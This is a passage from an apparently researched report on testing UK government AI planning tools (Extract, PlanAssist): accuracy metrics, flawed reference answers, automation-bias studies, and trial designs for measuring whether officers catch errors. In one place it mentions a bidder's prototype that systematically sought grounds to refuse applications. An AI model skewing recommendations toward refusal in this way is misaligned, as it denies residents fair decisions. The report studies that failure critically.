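i.AI also ran the whole test set three times to see how much the drafts varied. Extract's draft was good on all three runs for 64 per cent of documents, poor on all three for 22 per cent, and good on some runs but poor on others for the remaining 14 per cent. Article 4 Directions did worst: only 39 per cent were good every time, compared with 79 per cent of Conservation Area documents.

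The evaluation's text describes the mixed group as "around one in five", but its table gives 14 per cent. The table must be right for the test set, since the three shares have to add up to 100. But one in five is closer for the work councils have left. Half the test documents concerned Conservation Areas, the most consistent type. Weighting the results by the national mix of documents gives about 56 per cent good every time, 18 per cent mixed and 26 per cent poor every time.

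i.AI also highlights that Extract produced at least one good draft for 78 per cent of documents. That figure is generous, because an officer who uploads a document once gets one draft. The chance that this draft is good lies somewhere between 69 and 73 per cent on the test set, depending on how often the mixed documents came out well. The officer could run Extract again, but would then have to check each draft against the original to know which was better.

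The 22 per cent that failed every time are in one way less worrying than the mixed group. They point to a cause that somebody can look for, such as a map without road names, and i.AI could warn users about it. A document that succeeds on some runs and fails on others gives no such clue, and a tester who ran it only once would wrongly class it as one that always works or always fails.

### When the human record is wrong

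All these scores depend on the human record being right. i.AI could see that the dates in it often weren't. Of the records on the national platform, 26 per cent had no start date and 16 per cent had no name. i.AI therefore went back to the original tree orders and marked both Extract and the human records against them.

In 93 per cent of cases, Extract correctly gave the date on which the council made the order. The human records had the correct date in 66 per cent of cases, no date in 27 per cent and a wrong date in only 1 per cent. For the date on which the council later confirmed the order, Extract was correct in 74 per cent of cases and the human records in 59 per cent. About a quarter of the documents had no confirmation date, and Extract correctly left the field empty for nearly all of those.

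If i.AI had scored Extract's dates only by comparing them with the human records, the tool would have appeared to be right about 66% of the time instead of 93%. Worse, a team that used this score to improve the tool would have rewarded it for leaving dates out.

Extract sometimes listed trees that were missing from the council's record. i.AI found that these trees were in the original order, but the council had later removed their entries, for example because a tree had been felled. Extract had copied the order accurately, but the order was out of date. Its output is therefore correct if the user wants a transcript of the order, but wrong if they want a list of the trees that the law protects today.

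i.AI made no comparable check on the boundaries, which carry most weight in its results. If an officer traced a Conservation Area carelessly in 2009, Extract loses marks for tracing it well. Even two careful officers would not draw identical lines, and nobody has published how closely they would agree. One of the evaluation's stated aims was to compare Extract with human performance, but it does so only for dates. Asking two mapping specialists to digitise the same 50 documents independently would fill the gap fairly cheaply. If they matched each other at the 80 per cent threshold only nine times in ten, Extract's 81 to 89 per cent on Conservation Areas would look very good indeed.

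The choice of documents raises a more serious doubt. i.AI needed a human record to compare with, so it used documents that councils had already digitised, but Extract is meant for those they haven't. i.AI states its assumption that the two groups are alike. However, councils may well have digitised the clear, recent maps first and left the faded ones. The Conservation Area documents in the test were mostly recent appraisals, and the tree orders all came from authorities organised enough to have published some. The true success rate on the remaining documents is therefore probably lower than the estimate, though nobody can say by how much until councils report what they had to correct.

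It is also unclear whether any of the 413 documents came from the earlier test set that the developers used while building Extract. If so, Extract had an advantage on those documents. MHCLG Digital's *Extract using AI to unlock historic planning data* (2025) describes the earlier set as varied enough to include unusual cases but small enough for quick repeated testing.

### Drafts that contain a judgement

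Some of what PlanAssist puts in a draft report has a reference answer, such as whether an extension is 3.5 metres deep or whether the house is inside the Conservation Area. Testers can score such facts much as i.AI scored Extract, provided that somebody has checked the human answers first.

They also need enough cases that contain the feature the tool is meant to find. Destiny Evidence's *Aims and introduction*, a tutorial on testing software that extracts data from documents, explains that the number of examples required depends partly on how common the feature is. If one application in ten involves a protected tree, about ten of the 100 past applications that Camden supplied would involve one. A tool that misses a tenth of protected trees on average would still have a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten.

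The recommendation itself is harder to score. A high score is very easy to get on the obvious test, which is to run the tool on past applications and count how often it agrees with the council's decision. *Planning applications in England* (2026), the official statistics, reports that authorities granted 90 per cent of the 151,900 householder applications they decided in the year to March 2026. A program that recommended approval every time, without reading the application, would therefore agree with councils in nine cases out of ten. (The 151,900 total is well below the roughly 240,000 a year implied by the government's publicity for the two tools, and would reduce the likely caseload of the 15 beta councils from about 10,000 to about 6,500.)

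A tool's recall and precision for refusals give a planning manager more information than its overall rate of agreement with officers. If officers approved 900 of 1,000 past applications and refused 100, a tool that approves everything agrees with them in 90 per cent of cases. A second tool recommends refusal for 80 of the 100 applications that officers refused and for 90 of the 900 that they approved, so it agrees with them in 890 cases, or 89 per cent. The second tool is plainly more useful, despite its lower score. Its recall for refusals is 80 per cent, and its precision is 47 per cent (80 of its 170 recommended refusals).

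Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of easy agreement. It is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance if the tool and the officers each approved at their usual rates regardless of the case. For the tool that approves everything, A and C are both 0.90, so kappa is zero. For the other tool, C is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.764, and kappa is 0.53. Any agreement figure for PlanAssist should therefore come with the approval rate for the cases used to calculate it, or with separate results for approvals and refusals.

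Even a high kappa would show only that the tool reproduces what the council usually does. That has some value, since applicants can fairly expect a council to treat similar cases alike, and frequent disagreement would be a clear warning. But approval rates vary between councils. In the first quarter of 2026, excluding outliers, they ranged from 73 to 100 per cent for "other" developments, which are mostly householder applications. Local policies and the quality of the applications must explain part of that range. The rest probably reflects differences in strictness, so a lenient council would consider some of the tool's drafts wrong even if they matched a strict council's decisions perfectly.

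Officers in the same team also differ, which limits how high a tool can reasonably score. If two officers assess the same applications separately and agree 93 per cent of the time, a tool that agrees with one of them 97 per cent of the time probably reproduces that officer's habits or had access to the answers.

Some of the published decisions used as answers may be in the underlying model's training data, and PlanAssist could also find them when it searches for precedents, as the ministry wants it to do. If the team replays a loft conversion from March and lets the tool search the council's current records, the search may return the March decision itself. To prevent this, the team has to hide everything dated after the application was made. To guard against decisions in the training data, the team can use only cases decided after that data ends. It can also change a material fact, such as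 moving an extension two metres closer to the neighbour's window, and check whether the recommendation changes.

### Refusals come back and approvals mostly don't

Once officers use the tool on live cases, the main outside evidence of mistakes comes from what happens to their decisions afterwards. This evidence is lopsided in England because only applicants can appeal.

Inspectors decided 351 householder appeals in June 2026, half of them within about 12 weeks (Planning Inspectorate, 2026). At that pace they would decide about 4,200 a year. Councils refuse about 15,000 householder applications a year, so inspectors review a little over a quarter of the refusals and fewer than 3 per cent of all householder decisions.

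Successful appeals are also an imperfect measure of error. The inspector judges the case afresh and may simply disagree with the council. Applicants with weak cases often don't appeal. The Planning Inspectorate's *Is your appeal decision written in the stars* (2026) gives success rates for the larger appeals, which the Inspectorate counts separately from householder appeals. In 2025/26, applicants won 30 per cent of those decided on written evidence, 53 per cent of those with a hearing and 72 per cent of those with a full public inquiry. These differences probably reflect which cases go to each procedure more than how well councils decided them.

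The government nevertheless uses appeals as its official test of quality. A council risks being formally designated as underperforming if inspectors overturn more than 10 per cent of all its decisions. A council that approved everything would have no refusals to overturn and would get a perfect score. If PlanAssist nudged officers towards approval, the participating councils would therefore appear to be making better decisions, even if the developments they approved blocked light to residents' homes.

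Neighbours who object to an approval can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether the council acted lawfully, not whether the extension is a good idea. Few people will pay lawyers to fight over a neighbour's extension, but Bronwen Manby did, and her case illustrates the kind of error that a test based on past decisions would miss.

Hackney council granted a householder application, and its officer's report mentioned the 45-degree rule, a rule of thumb for loss of light. Under the rule, an officer draws a line at 45 degrees from the middle of the neighbour's nearest window and checks whether the extension crosses it. According to Burges Salmon's *Key July judgments from the Planning Court*, the report accepted that the rule was relevant but never concluded whether the proposal complied or, if it didn't, why the council should grant permission anyway. Nobody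 had established where the middle of the window was. Solicitors Journal's *R (Manby) v Hackney* explains that the judge held that taking a rule into account requires more than lip service. The court quashed the permission in July 2026.

A language model could easily write the same report, naming the right policy without applying it, and someone checking the draft for factual errors would find none. If a team had replayed this application before the ruling, they would have used Hackney's decision as the reference answer. They would then have marked a draft with the same omission as correct, and one that included the angle measurement and recommended refusal as wrong.

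Two officers had signed the report, and the judge treated its reasons as belonging to both. The council therefore could not rely on the argument that one officer had written it for a colleague who already knew the details. With PlanAssist, the officer who accepts a draft and the senior officer who signs it off will both have to answer for reasoning that neither of them wrote.

Larger schemes attract better-funded opponents. In September 2026 the High Court quashed Hounslow council's permission for 132 flats in Chiswick because the officers' report had misled the planning committee, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers' report*. A planning inspector had earlier approved a different scheme on the same site, which the developer could have built instead. The officers criticised that scheme on grounds the inspector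 had rejected. This made the new proposal look better by comparison, and councillors approved it on that basis.

The Chiswick Calendar's *Hounslow planning officers accused of misleading councillors in Judicial Review* reported that the campaigners' real complaint was that the building was too tall and would spoil a historic area. They could not win in court on that ground, so they challenged the report instead. Two months earlier, another group had overturned permission for a Tottenham Hotspur training ground in Enfield by showing that the council had concealed its own ecologist's disagreement from the committee, according to Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield*. Judicial review therefore exposes some unlawful reports, where somebody was willing to spend a lot of money on a challenge. A lawful report that makes a poor judgement about a neighbour's light will not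 appear in any statistics.

### What an expert can see in four drafts

People can find some faults without a reference answer. Mike Kiely, for example, needed only three or four drafts from another bidder's prototype (described in the last section) to notice that the system looked for grounds to refuse, because he read the reasoning as well as the outcome.

Planning officers have to weigh a problem against everything else before they refuse an application, so a draft that skips the weighing is defective even if refusal is the right decision. An experienced team leader can see that omission by reading the draft, and would probably also have noticed the gap in Hackney's report. An agreement score would have revealed neither fault, or would have shown the prototype's only as a lot of unexplained disagreement.

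Kiely could not learn from so few drafts how often the system made this mistake. He did not say how many applications there were or how the company had chosen them. If the system had recommended refusal in four out of four, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its refusal rate would run from about 40 to 100 per cent. The lower end is still four times the national rate, so he would have been right to object, but for a council, refusing two in five applications is very different from refusing all of them. If the company had picked awkward cases to show off its system, that range would not apply to ordinary ones.

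Detecting smaller biases takes far more cases. With Camden's 100 applications, a measured refusal rate of 10 per cent could be out by about six percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to three points takes around 400 applications. If every council followed a tool that advised refusing 13 per cent of applications instead of the 10 per cent officers refused, about 4,500 more households would be turned down each year. No expert could detect that difference by reading a handful of drafts.

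The company assured Kiely that the system would learn. To do so, it would need examples of wrong refusals, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference answer. Inspectors provide some examples when they allow appeals, about three months later. Applicants accept many more refusals without appealing, and somebody would have to read those reports and decide which ones a good officer would not have written.

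## Do professional users notice when the tool is wrong?

The ministry relies on planning officers to catch the mistakes that Extract and PlanAssist make. How well this protects residents depends on the officers' catch rate, the share of faulty drafts that they notice and correct. Nobody has published a catch rate for either tool. Researchers have tested doctors, recruiters, bankers and civil servants, and interviewed social workers. These professionals caught some errors and missed others, and the results varied a great deal with the kind of error and how the tool fitted into their work.

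### Acting on a wrong draft and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, where the user acts on a wrong suggestion. For example, PlanAssist's draft might give the depth of a rear extension as three metres when the drawing shows four, and an officer might approve the report without looking at the drawing. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, where the user misses something because the tool did not flag it. If the draft does not mention a protected tree, an officer who used to search the tree records herself may no longer do so.

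Omissions are harder to catch, such as a policy that PlanAssist fails to find. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* gives examples from Healthwatch England, which represents patients, of inaccurate AI-written medical records. One patient's scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a serious nerve condition, but the tool recorded that the patient had the condition. Other tools left out instructions for repeat prescriptions. Patients found these errors, apparently after their clinicians had missed them.

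Omissions matter even more when software chooses which cases officials see. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department promises that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases. Staff can therefore correct the model's false alarms, but the review programme gives them no reason to open a claim the model did not select.

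Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. An officer who distrusts PlanAssist might delete a correct warning about flood risk. A manager who tells staff to be more suspicious of the tool may reduce over-reliance but make aversion worse.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out the plan for a randomised trial of how doctors respond to faulty advice from a language model in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside ordinary reference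 sources. Half the doctors received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1 per cent with the flawed set.

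These averages cover all six cases, although the researchers tampered with only three. If the whole gap came from those three, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other doctors, the gap among those who saw the errors was around 40 points. This rough calculation suggests that these doctors were poorly protected against the errors despite their training.

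However, the trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group getting less help, not from the errors misleading it. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would have had less help than one given error-free suggestions. If doctors working alone would have scored 78 per cent, the error-free suggestions raised scores by about seven points and the flawed set lowered them by about five.

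The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three cases again contained errors. Half the doctors were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a score and a red, amber or green light beside each suggestion. The researchers calculated the score by averaging ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors given this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

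The warnings may work less well in practice. The researchers planted errors that ChatGPT had not made, so other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material may well make the same one and give it a green light. The three models also could not flag a Tree Preservation Order that is missing from the digital records they all search.

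### Citations and rare errors

PlanAssist's drafts cite their sources, which should help officers check them, but a citation may also persuade people who do not check it properly. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' answers with and without a language model's help. The help raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent, but doctors who had been right resisted incorrect advice 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

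The doctors themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer, so cause and effect may be partly reversed. A doctor already convinced by the answer will tend to read the source as supporting it. Either explanation is a problem for a planning officer, because a draft with the same fault as Hackney's report would cite a real policy, and an officer who followed the link would find it.

When a tool is rarely wrong, the overall rate of harm can be low even if professionals miss many of its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* describes a 2026 trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. Of the 5,264 readings with AI, 12 (0.2 per cent) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate of harm when it was wrong was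 10 per cent.

The 0.2 per cent figure is a fair estimate of how often this tool misled these pathologists, but the 10 per cent figure is a better guide to what would happen if the tool were wrong more often, for instance on samples from a hospital with different equipment. The trial is still fairly encouraging about specialists who look at the original evidence themselves. In another study of doctors, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), participants rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. They were more easily misled when they saw the AI's output early, and they sometimes rejected correct suggestions.

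### Recruiters and bankers who resisted advice but absorbed its bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a subtler fault, advice that consistently favours one group over another. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did timed sums and played a game in which they chose how much borrowed money to return. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each applicant had done. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both.

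In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. The researchers paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. They randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic model. They told those with a model which kind it was, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead to discrimination.

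The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, but they followed neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by following the model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

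Yet the bias affected the decisions. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with a fair model and became a preference for men with a generic one. The generic models also shifted choices against Italians. A weak influence on each decision can change the overall result if it always acts in the same direction. A planning tool could therefore cause the small rise in refusals considered in the last section even if officers often disagreed with it.

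The experiment was artificial in important ways. A poor choice cost the professionals a few euros at most. They could not meet the applicants or read their references, so they had little information to help them tell when a model was wrong about a particular person. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and planning officers likewise get little feedback on approvals.

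### Two minutes or line by line

The best recent evidence from British public services concerns tools that record a social worker's conversation and draft the official notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, conducted 39 interviews about these tools, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. Its researcher Oliver Bruff described the findings in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* (transcript).

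The interviewees agreed that they were responsible for checking the drafts but disagreed about what checking involved. Some read the draft quickly for two minutes and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, and a few took so long that they saved no time. One interviewee found that her draft mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had discussed in the conversation. She removed the passage before it reached the council's records.

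The social workers felt confident of catching such errors, so none said that any had got into their own records. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Both accounts can be honest, since a reviewer knows only about the errors she has caught. For the same reason, surveying officers about whether they spot PlanAssist's mistakes would be a poor way to find out how many they miss.

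Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, writes that some social workers in the 17 local authorities studied spent hours checking. She adds that they may find a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries harder to spot than a plain inaccuracy. The institute's report, quoted by Rowley in *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that the quality of oversight was uneven because some social workers were less aware of the risks than others. Interviews on this scale cannot show how often errors get through, and most councils' own evaluations have focused on time savings.

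Social workers took part in the conversation, so they can check the draft against their own memory of it. A planning officer who opens PlanAssist's draft before the application has no memory of the case to check it against. She can make the same check only by reading the drawings and objections first, which would use up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

### Earlier studies of officials

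*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a set of experiments in the Netherlands that included 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow it when it was attributed to an algorithm. Participants in an earlier sample more readily accepted advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it was attributed to, but the civil servants did not. The researchers thought this was because the civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

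This result is reassuring, but it only compares trust in software with trust in colleagues. An official who accepts bad advice equally readily from both would show no special trust in algorithms, but would still approve faulty drafts. In an experiment with Dutch police officers, also published in 2023, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement, and that adding an explanation did not increase their trust.

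The strongest evidence that staff can catch errors comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Because the fault was accidental, staff were doing their real jobs and did not know that their handling of the faulty scores would later be studied.

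Cheng and colleagues later examined four years of decisions in the same service, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward for investigation. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent, a kind of correction that the recruiters and bankers in the European experiment mostly failed to make.

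### Why the findings differ

Access to independent evidence probably explains much of the difference. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had only the six facts about each applicant that the generic models had used. A planning officer who has visited the site is more like the Allegheny staff than one who works only from the draft.

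Rejecting a draft report takes more work than ignoring a risk score, because the officer then has to write a new report. Fluent text also makes errors more believable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that language models' fluent explanations increase their credibility. More detailed explanations do not reliably help users spot mistakes. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

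*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* also reports that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. In a 2010 review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey similarly found that people monitor a system less well when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. That may explain why 20 hours of training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. A planning officer with a backlog and an eight-week deadline faces similar competing demands.

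A long run of correct drafts makes checking feel pointless. If one draft in 50 has a serious fault and a thorough check takes 20 minutes, an officer spends almost 17 hours checking for every serious fault she could find. Most people would start to skim, and usually they would miss nothing serious. In the Pakistan trial, half of the altered set was wrong, so a suspicious doctor would soon have found an error and had reason to keep checking. As PlanAssist improves, the total number of errors should fall, but officers may well catch a smaller share of them.

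Users may also follow incorrect advice because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, gives this reason alongside a failure to notice signs of error. More time for checking would help an officer who overlooks a wrong measurement more than it would help a junior officer who sees the discrepancy but assumes the tool must be right.

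### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Google DeepMind's announcement that officers approved more than 70 per cent of PlanAssist's drafts unchanged sounds like evidence that the tool is accurate and that officers are checking it. It is compatible with very different levels of both. Let *s* be the share of drafts that are sound, and suppose that officers never edit those. Let *d* be the catch rate. Officers then approve all the sound drafts and the faulty ones they miss:

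Unedited acceptance rate = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

If 70 per cent of drafts are sound and officers catch every fault, the acceptance rate is 70 per cent and no faulty draft gets through. If only half the drafts are sound and officers catch 60 per cent of the faulty ones, the acceptance rate is still 70 per cent (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40), but 20 per cent of all drafts get through with a fault. These make up 29 per cent of the drafts that officers approve unchanged.

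| Sound drafts (s) | Catch rate (d) | Unedited acceptance rate | Cases that pass with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| 60% | 75% | 70% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 90% | 40% |

In the last row, the tool stays the same but officers become less careful. Acceptance rises from 70 to 90 per cent, and a manager watching that figure would probably conclude the tool had improved.

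In practice officers also edit sound drafts, perhaps because they dislike the wording. If they edit a share *e* of them, the acceptance rate becomes s(1 − e) + (1 − s)(1 − d). If 80 per cent of drafts are sound, and officers edit a fifth of those and catch 70 per cent of the faulty ones, acceptance is again 70 per cent, and 6 per cent of cases pass with a fault.

The acceptance rate becomes more useful once experts have measured *s* separately by examining a sample of drafts before officers see them. The share of cases that pass with a fault must then be at least the acceptance rate minus *s*. i.AI estimated that between 59 and 72 per cent of Extract's drafts met its standard. If councils published 90 per cent of the drafts unedited, at least 18 per cent of all drafts would be published without meeting that standard.

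A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same faults. If an officer and the senior officer who signs off the report each caught 60 per cent of faulty drafts independently, together they would catch 84 per cent. They are likely to catch fewer than that, because both read the same persuasive text and the senior officer may assume that her colleague has already checked the measurements.

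### Edit logs and review times

A log of every change can show what officers correct, and whether they keep correcting the same policy or type of drawing. The ministry could also use it to compare officers who handle similar cases. If one changes the substance of 2 per cent of drafts and another changes 20 per cent, at least one of them is probably checking badly or rewriting too much. Someone would have to reread the cases to find out which, and the log does not record faults that everybody missed.

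Rules about editing can make the log less informative. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff there must edit every AI-written note and take ownership of it. Line managers then do a further quality check. The rule may well make people read more carefully, but it also reduces the unedited acceptance rate to zero, and a busy social worker can satisfy it with a trivial change, such as moving a comma. An edit also doesn't prove that the draft is now right, because an officer may correct a misspelt street name but leave a wrong measurement.

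Review times are most useful for identifying checks that were too quick to be thorough. An officer who approves a ten-page report 40 seconds after opening it has not compared it with the drawings. A long review is much weaker evidence that a check was thorough, since the officer may have left the report open while taking a phone call. It would help to record whether officers opened the drawings, the objections and the cited policies, and whether they did so before or after reading the draft. Officers may reasonably object to such close monitoring, especially if managers could use it to judge their speed. They may also start opening documents just so that the software records it.

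The ministry could learn from these records how officers behaved, but not how many faulty drafts they caught. To count those, it has to know which drafts were faulty, either because experts have checked them separately or because someone has planted known mistakes (seeded errors) in them.

### The dispute over human review

Governments commonly answer worries about these tools by promising that a human will always decide. The promise has a legal basis in the European Union. Gaudeul and colleagues explain that EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that the AI Act requires human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights. According to *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention. The article treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness.

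A council has good reason to keep a person in charge even if that person misses many errors. A resident can ask an officer to explain a refusal, and a court can hold the council to the reasons the officer gave. An officer can also respond to a case the designers didn't expect, such as a disabled applicant who needs an unusually large ground-floor extension. The Allegheny staff showed that people can sometimes correct the software's errors too.

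The public also wants someone to check what AI writes. Meers, Leishman and Salter ran a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, who read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version the social worker took notes by hand, in another AI wrote a summary that the social worker then checked, and in a third AI wrote the summary and no check was mentioned. Meers told the CELCIS webinar that attitudes were much worse in the third version on nearly every measure. The checked summary did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on providing enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case. The carers were told that the summary had been checked, but they could not know whether the check would have caught a mistake.

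Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers to catch errors in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. He also thought the policies make it easier to adopt faulty tools, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer, and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. He wanted the public to then be able to review that justification.

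Walter (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a policy brief on the AI Act, arguing that governments should use human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article accepts that oversight sometimes succeeds and calls for tests to establish when.

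Green objected to agencies treating the presence of a human as evidence of safety. The later studies mostly support him on that point, even though the doctors in Pakistan had training, time and other sources to consult, and the European professionals were explicitly warned about bias. His critics can fairly reply that his standard is demanding and that the alternative to an imperfect reviewer may be no reviewer, but he was not arguing for automatic decisions. If the ministry wants to cite officers' review as a safeguard for PlanAssist, it should use the beta to measure how often officers catch wrong statements and, separately, how often they catch omissions.

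Responsibility should also reflect how much a reviewer can realistically do. Parker found that social workers were taking full responsibility for transcription tools, including risks they might be unable to assess. On 20 November 2026 the government published non-statutory guidance on AI in social care. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that professional judgement should remain central and that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting AI use. For a planning authority, that would include giving officers enough time to check a draft against the drawings, and not counting all of that time as saved.

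## Which trial designs can measure error detection and better decisions?

A council considering PlanAssist would want to know how many of the tool's mistakes its officers will catch, and whether they will make better decisions with it. Officers can do well on one measure and not the other. An officer might miss half the faulty drafts and still decide better than before, because the tool finds policies she used to overlook. She might also catch nearly every fault and reach the same decisions she would have reached alone. Teams tend to use the cheapest trial designs first, but these don't measure either error detection or decision quality well.

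### Interviews, replayed cases and shadow running

In the simplest design, a researcher watches an officer use the tool, asks her to think aloud, and notes where she hesitates and which documents she opens. A few users are enough to find common problems. If a quarter of all users would misread a button, a test with eight users, the number in Extract's alpha, has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Rare faults in the drafts are much easier to miss. If one draft in 50 has a serious fault and each of the eight users reads five drafts, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of them sees a faulty draft.

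Officers cannot report errors in interviews if they never noticed them. Planners told MHCLG Digital that PlanAssist made their work more satisfying, which suggests that officers would use it but does not show that its drafts were correct.

Replaying past cases gives the team a reference answer for each draft, though these answers have the weaknesses described earlier. The team can replay the same cases whenever Google updates the underlying model and find out within hours whether the tool has got worse at something. If officers review the replayed drafts, researchers can control what they see without putting any resident at risk. But the officers know nothing depends on the result. Some will check more carefully than usual because they are in a test, and others less carefully because the council decided the case months ago. They also can't visit the site as it was or telephone the architect.

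In shadow running, the tool drafts reports on live cases, but nobody involved in the decision sees them. Once the council has decided, the team compares each draft with the officer's report. The tool cannot copy a decision that hasn't been made, and it is tested on current drawings and objections, including letters written by chatbots. The team must save each draft before the decision and leave it unaltered. When the two reports differ, the officer's is not necessarily right, so another planner who doesn't know which one came from the software should examine the case. She should also examine some cases where the reports agree, because both may have missed the same tree preservation order.

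A council can use shadow running to measure how often the tool would have been wrong on the council's own applications, but not how often officers would catch those errors, because they have had no chance to do so. Shadow running also saves no time, so councils have little reason to continue it for long.

### Two officers on the same case

In blind double assessment, two officers judge the same application separately, one with the tool and one without. A panel of experienced planners then reads both reports without knowing which officer used the tool, and decides whether each is sound. Because both officers judge the same application, the tool cannot look better just because it was used on easier cases.

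Suppose officers assess 100 applications in this way. The panel finds both reports sound in 80 cases and neither sound in two. In 12 cases only the report written without the tool is sound, and in six only the report written with it. The comparison depends entirely on the 18 cases where just one report is sound. If the tool made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to six about a quarter of the time. The team would need around 390 applications for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

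When two officers assess the same case, one with the tool and one without, one of them may be better at the job, so the team should randomly choose who uses the tool on each case. It should also give some cases to two officers who both work without it. If those pairs disagree on 7 per cent of recommendations, a similar rate of disagreement between officers with and without the tool is no higher than would be expected if neither used it.

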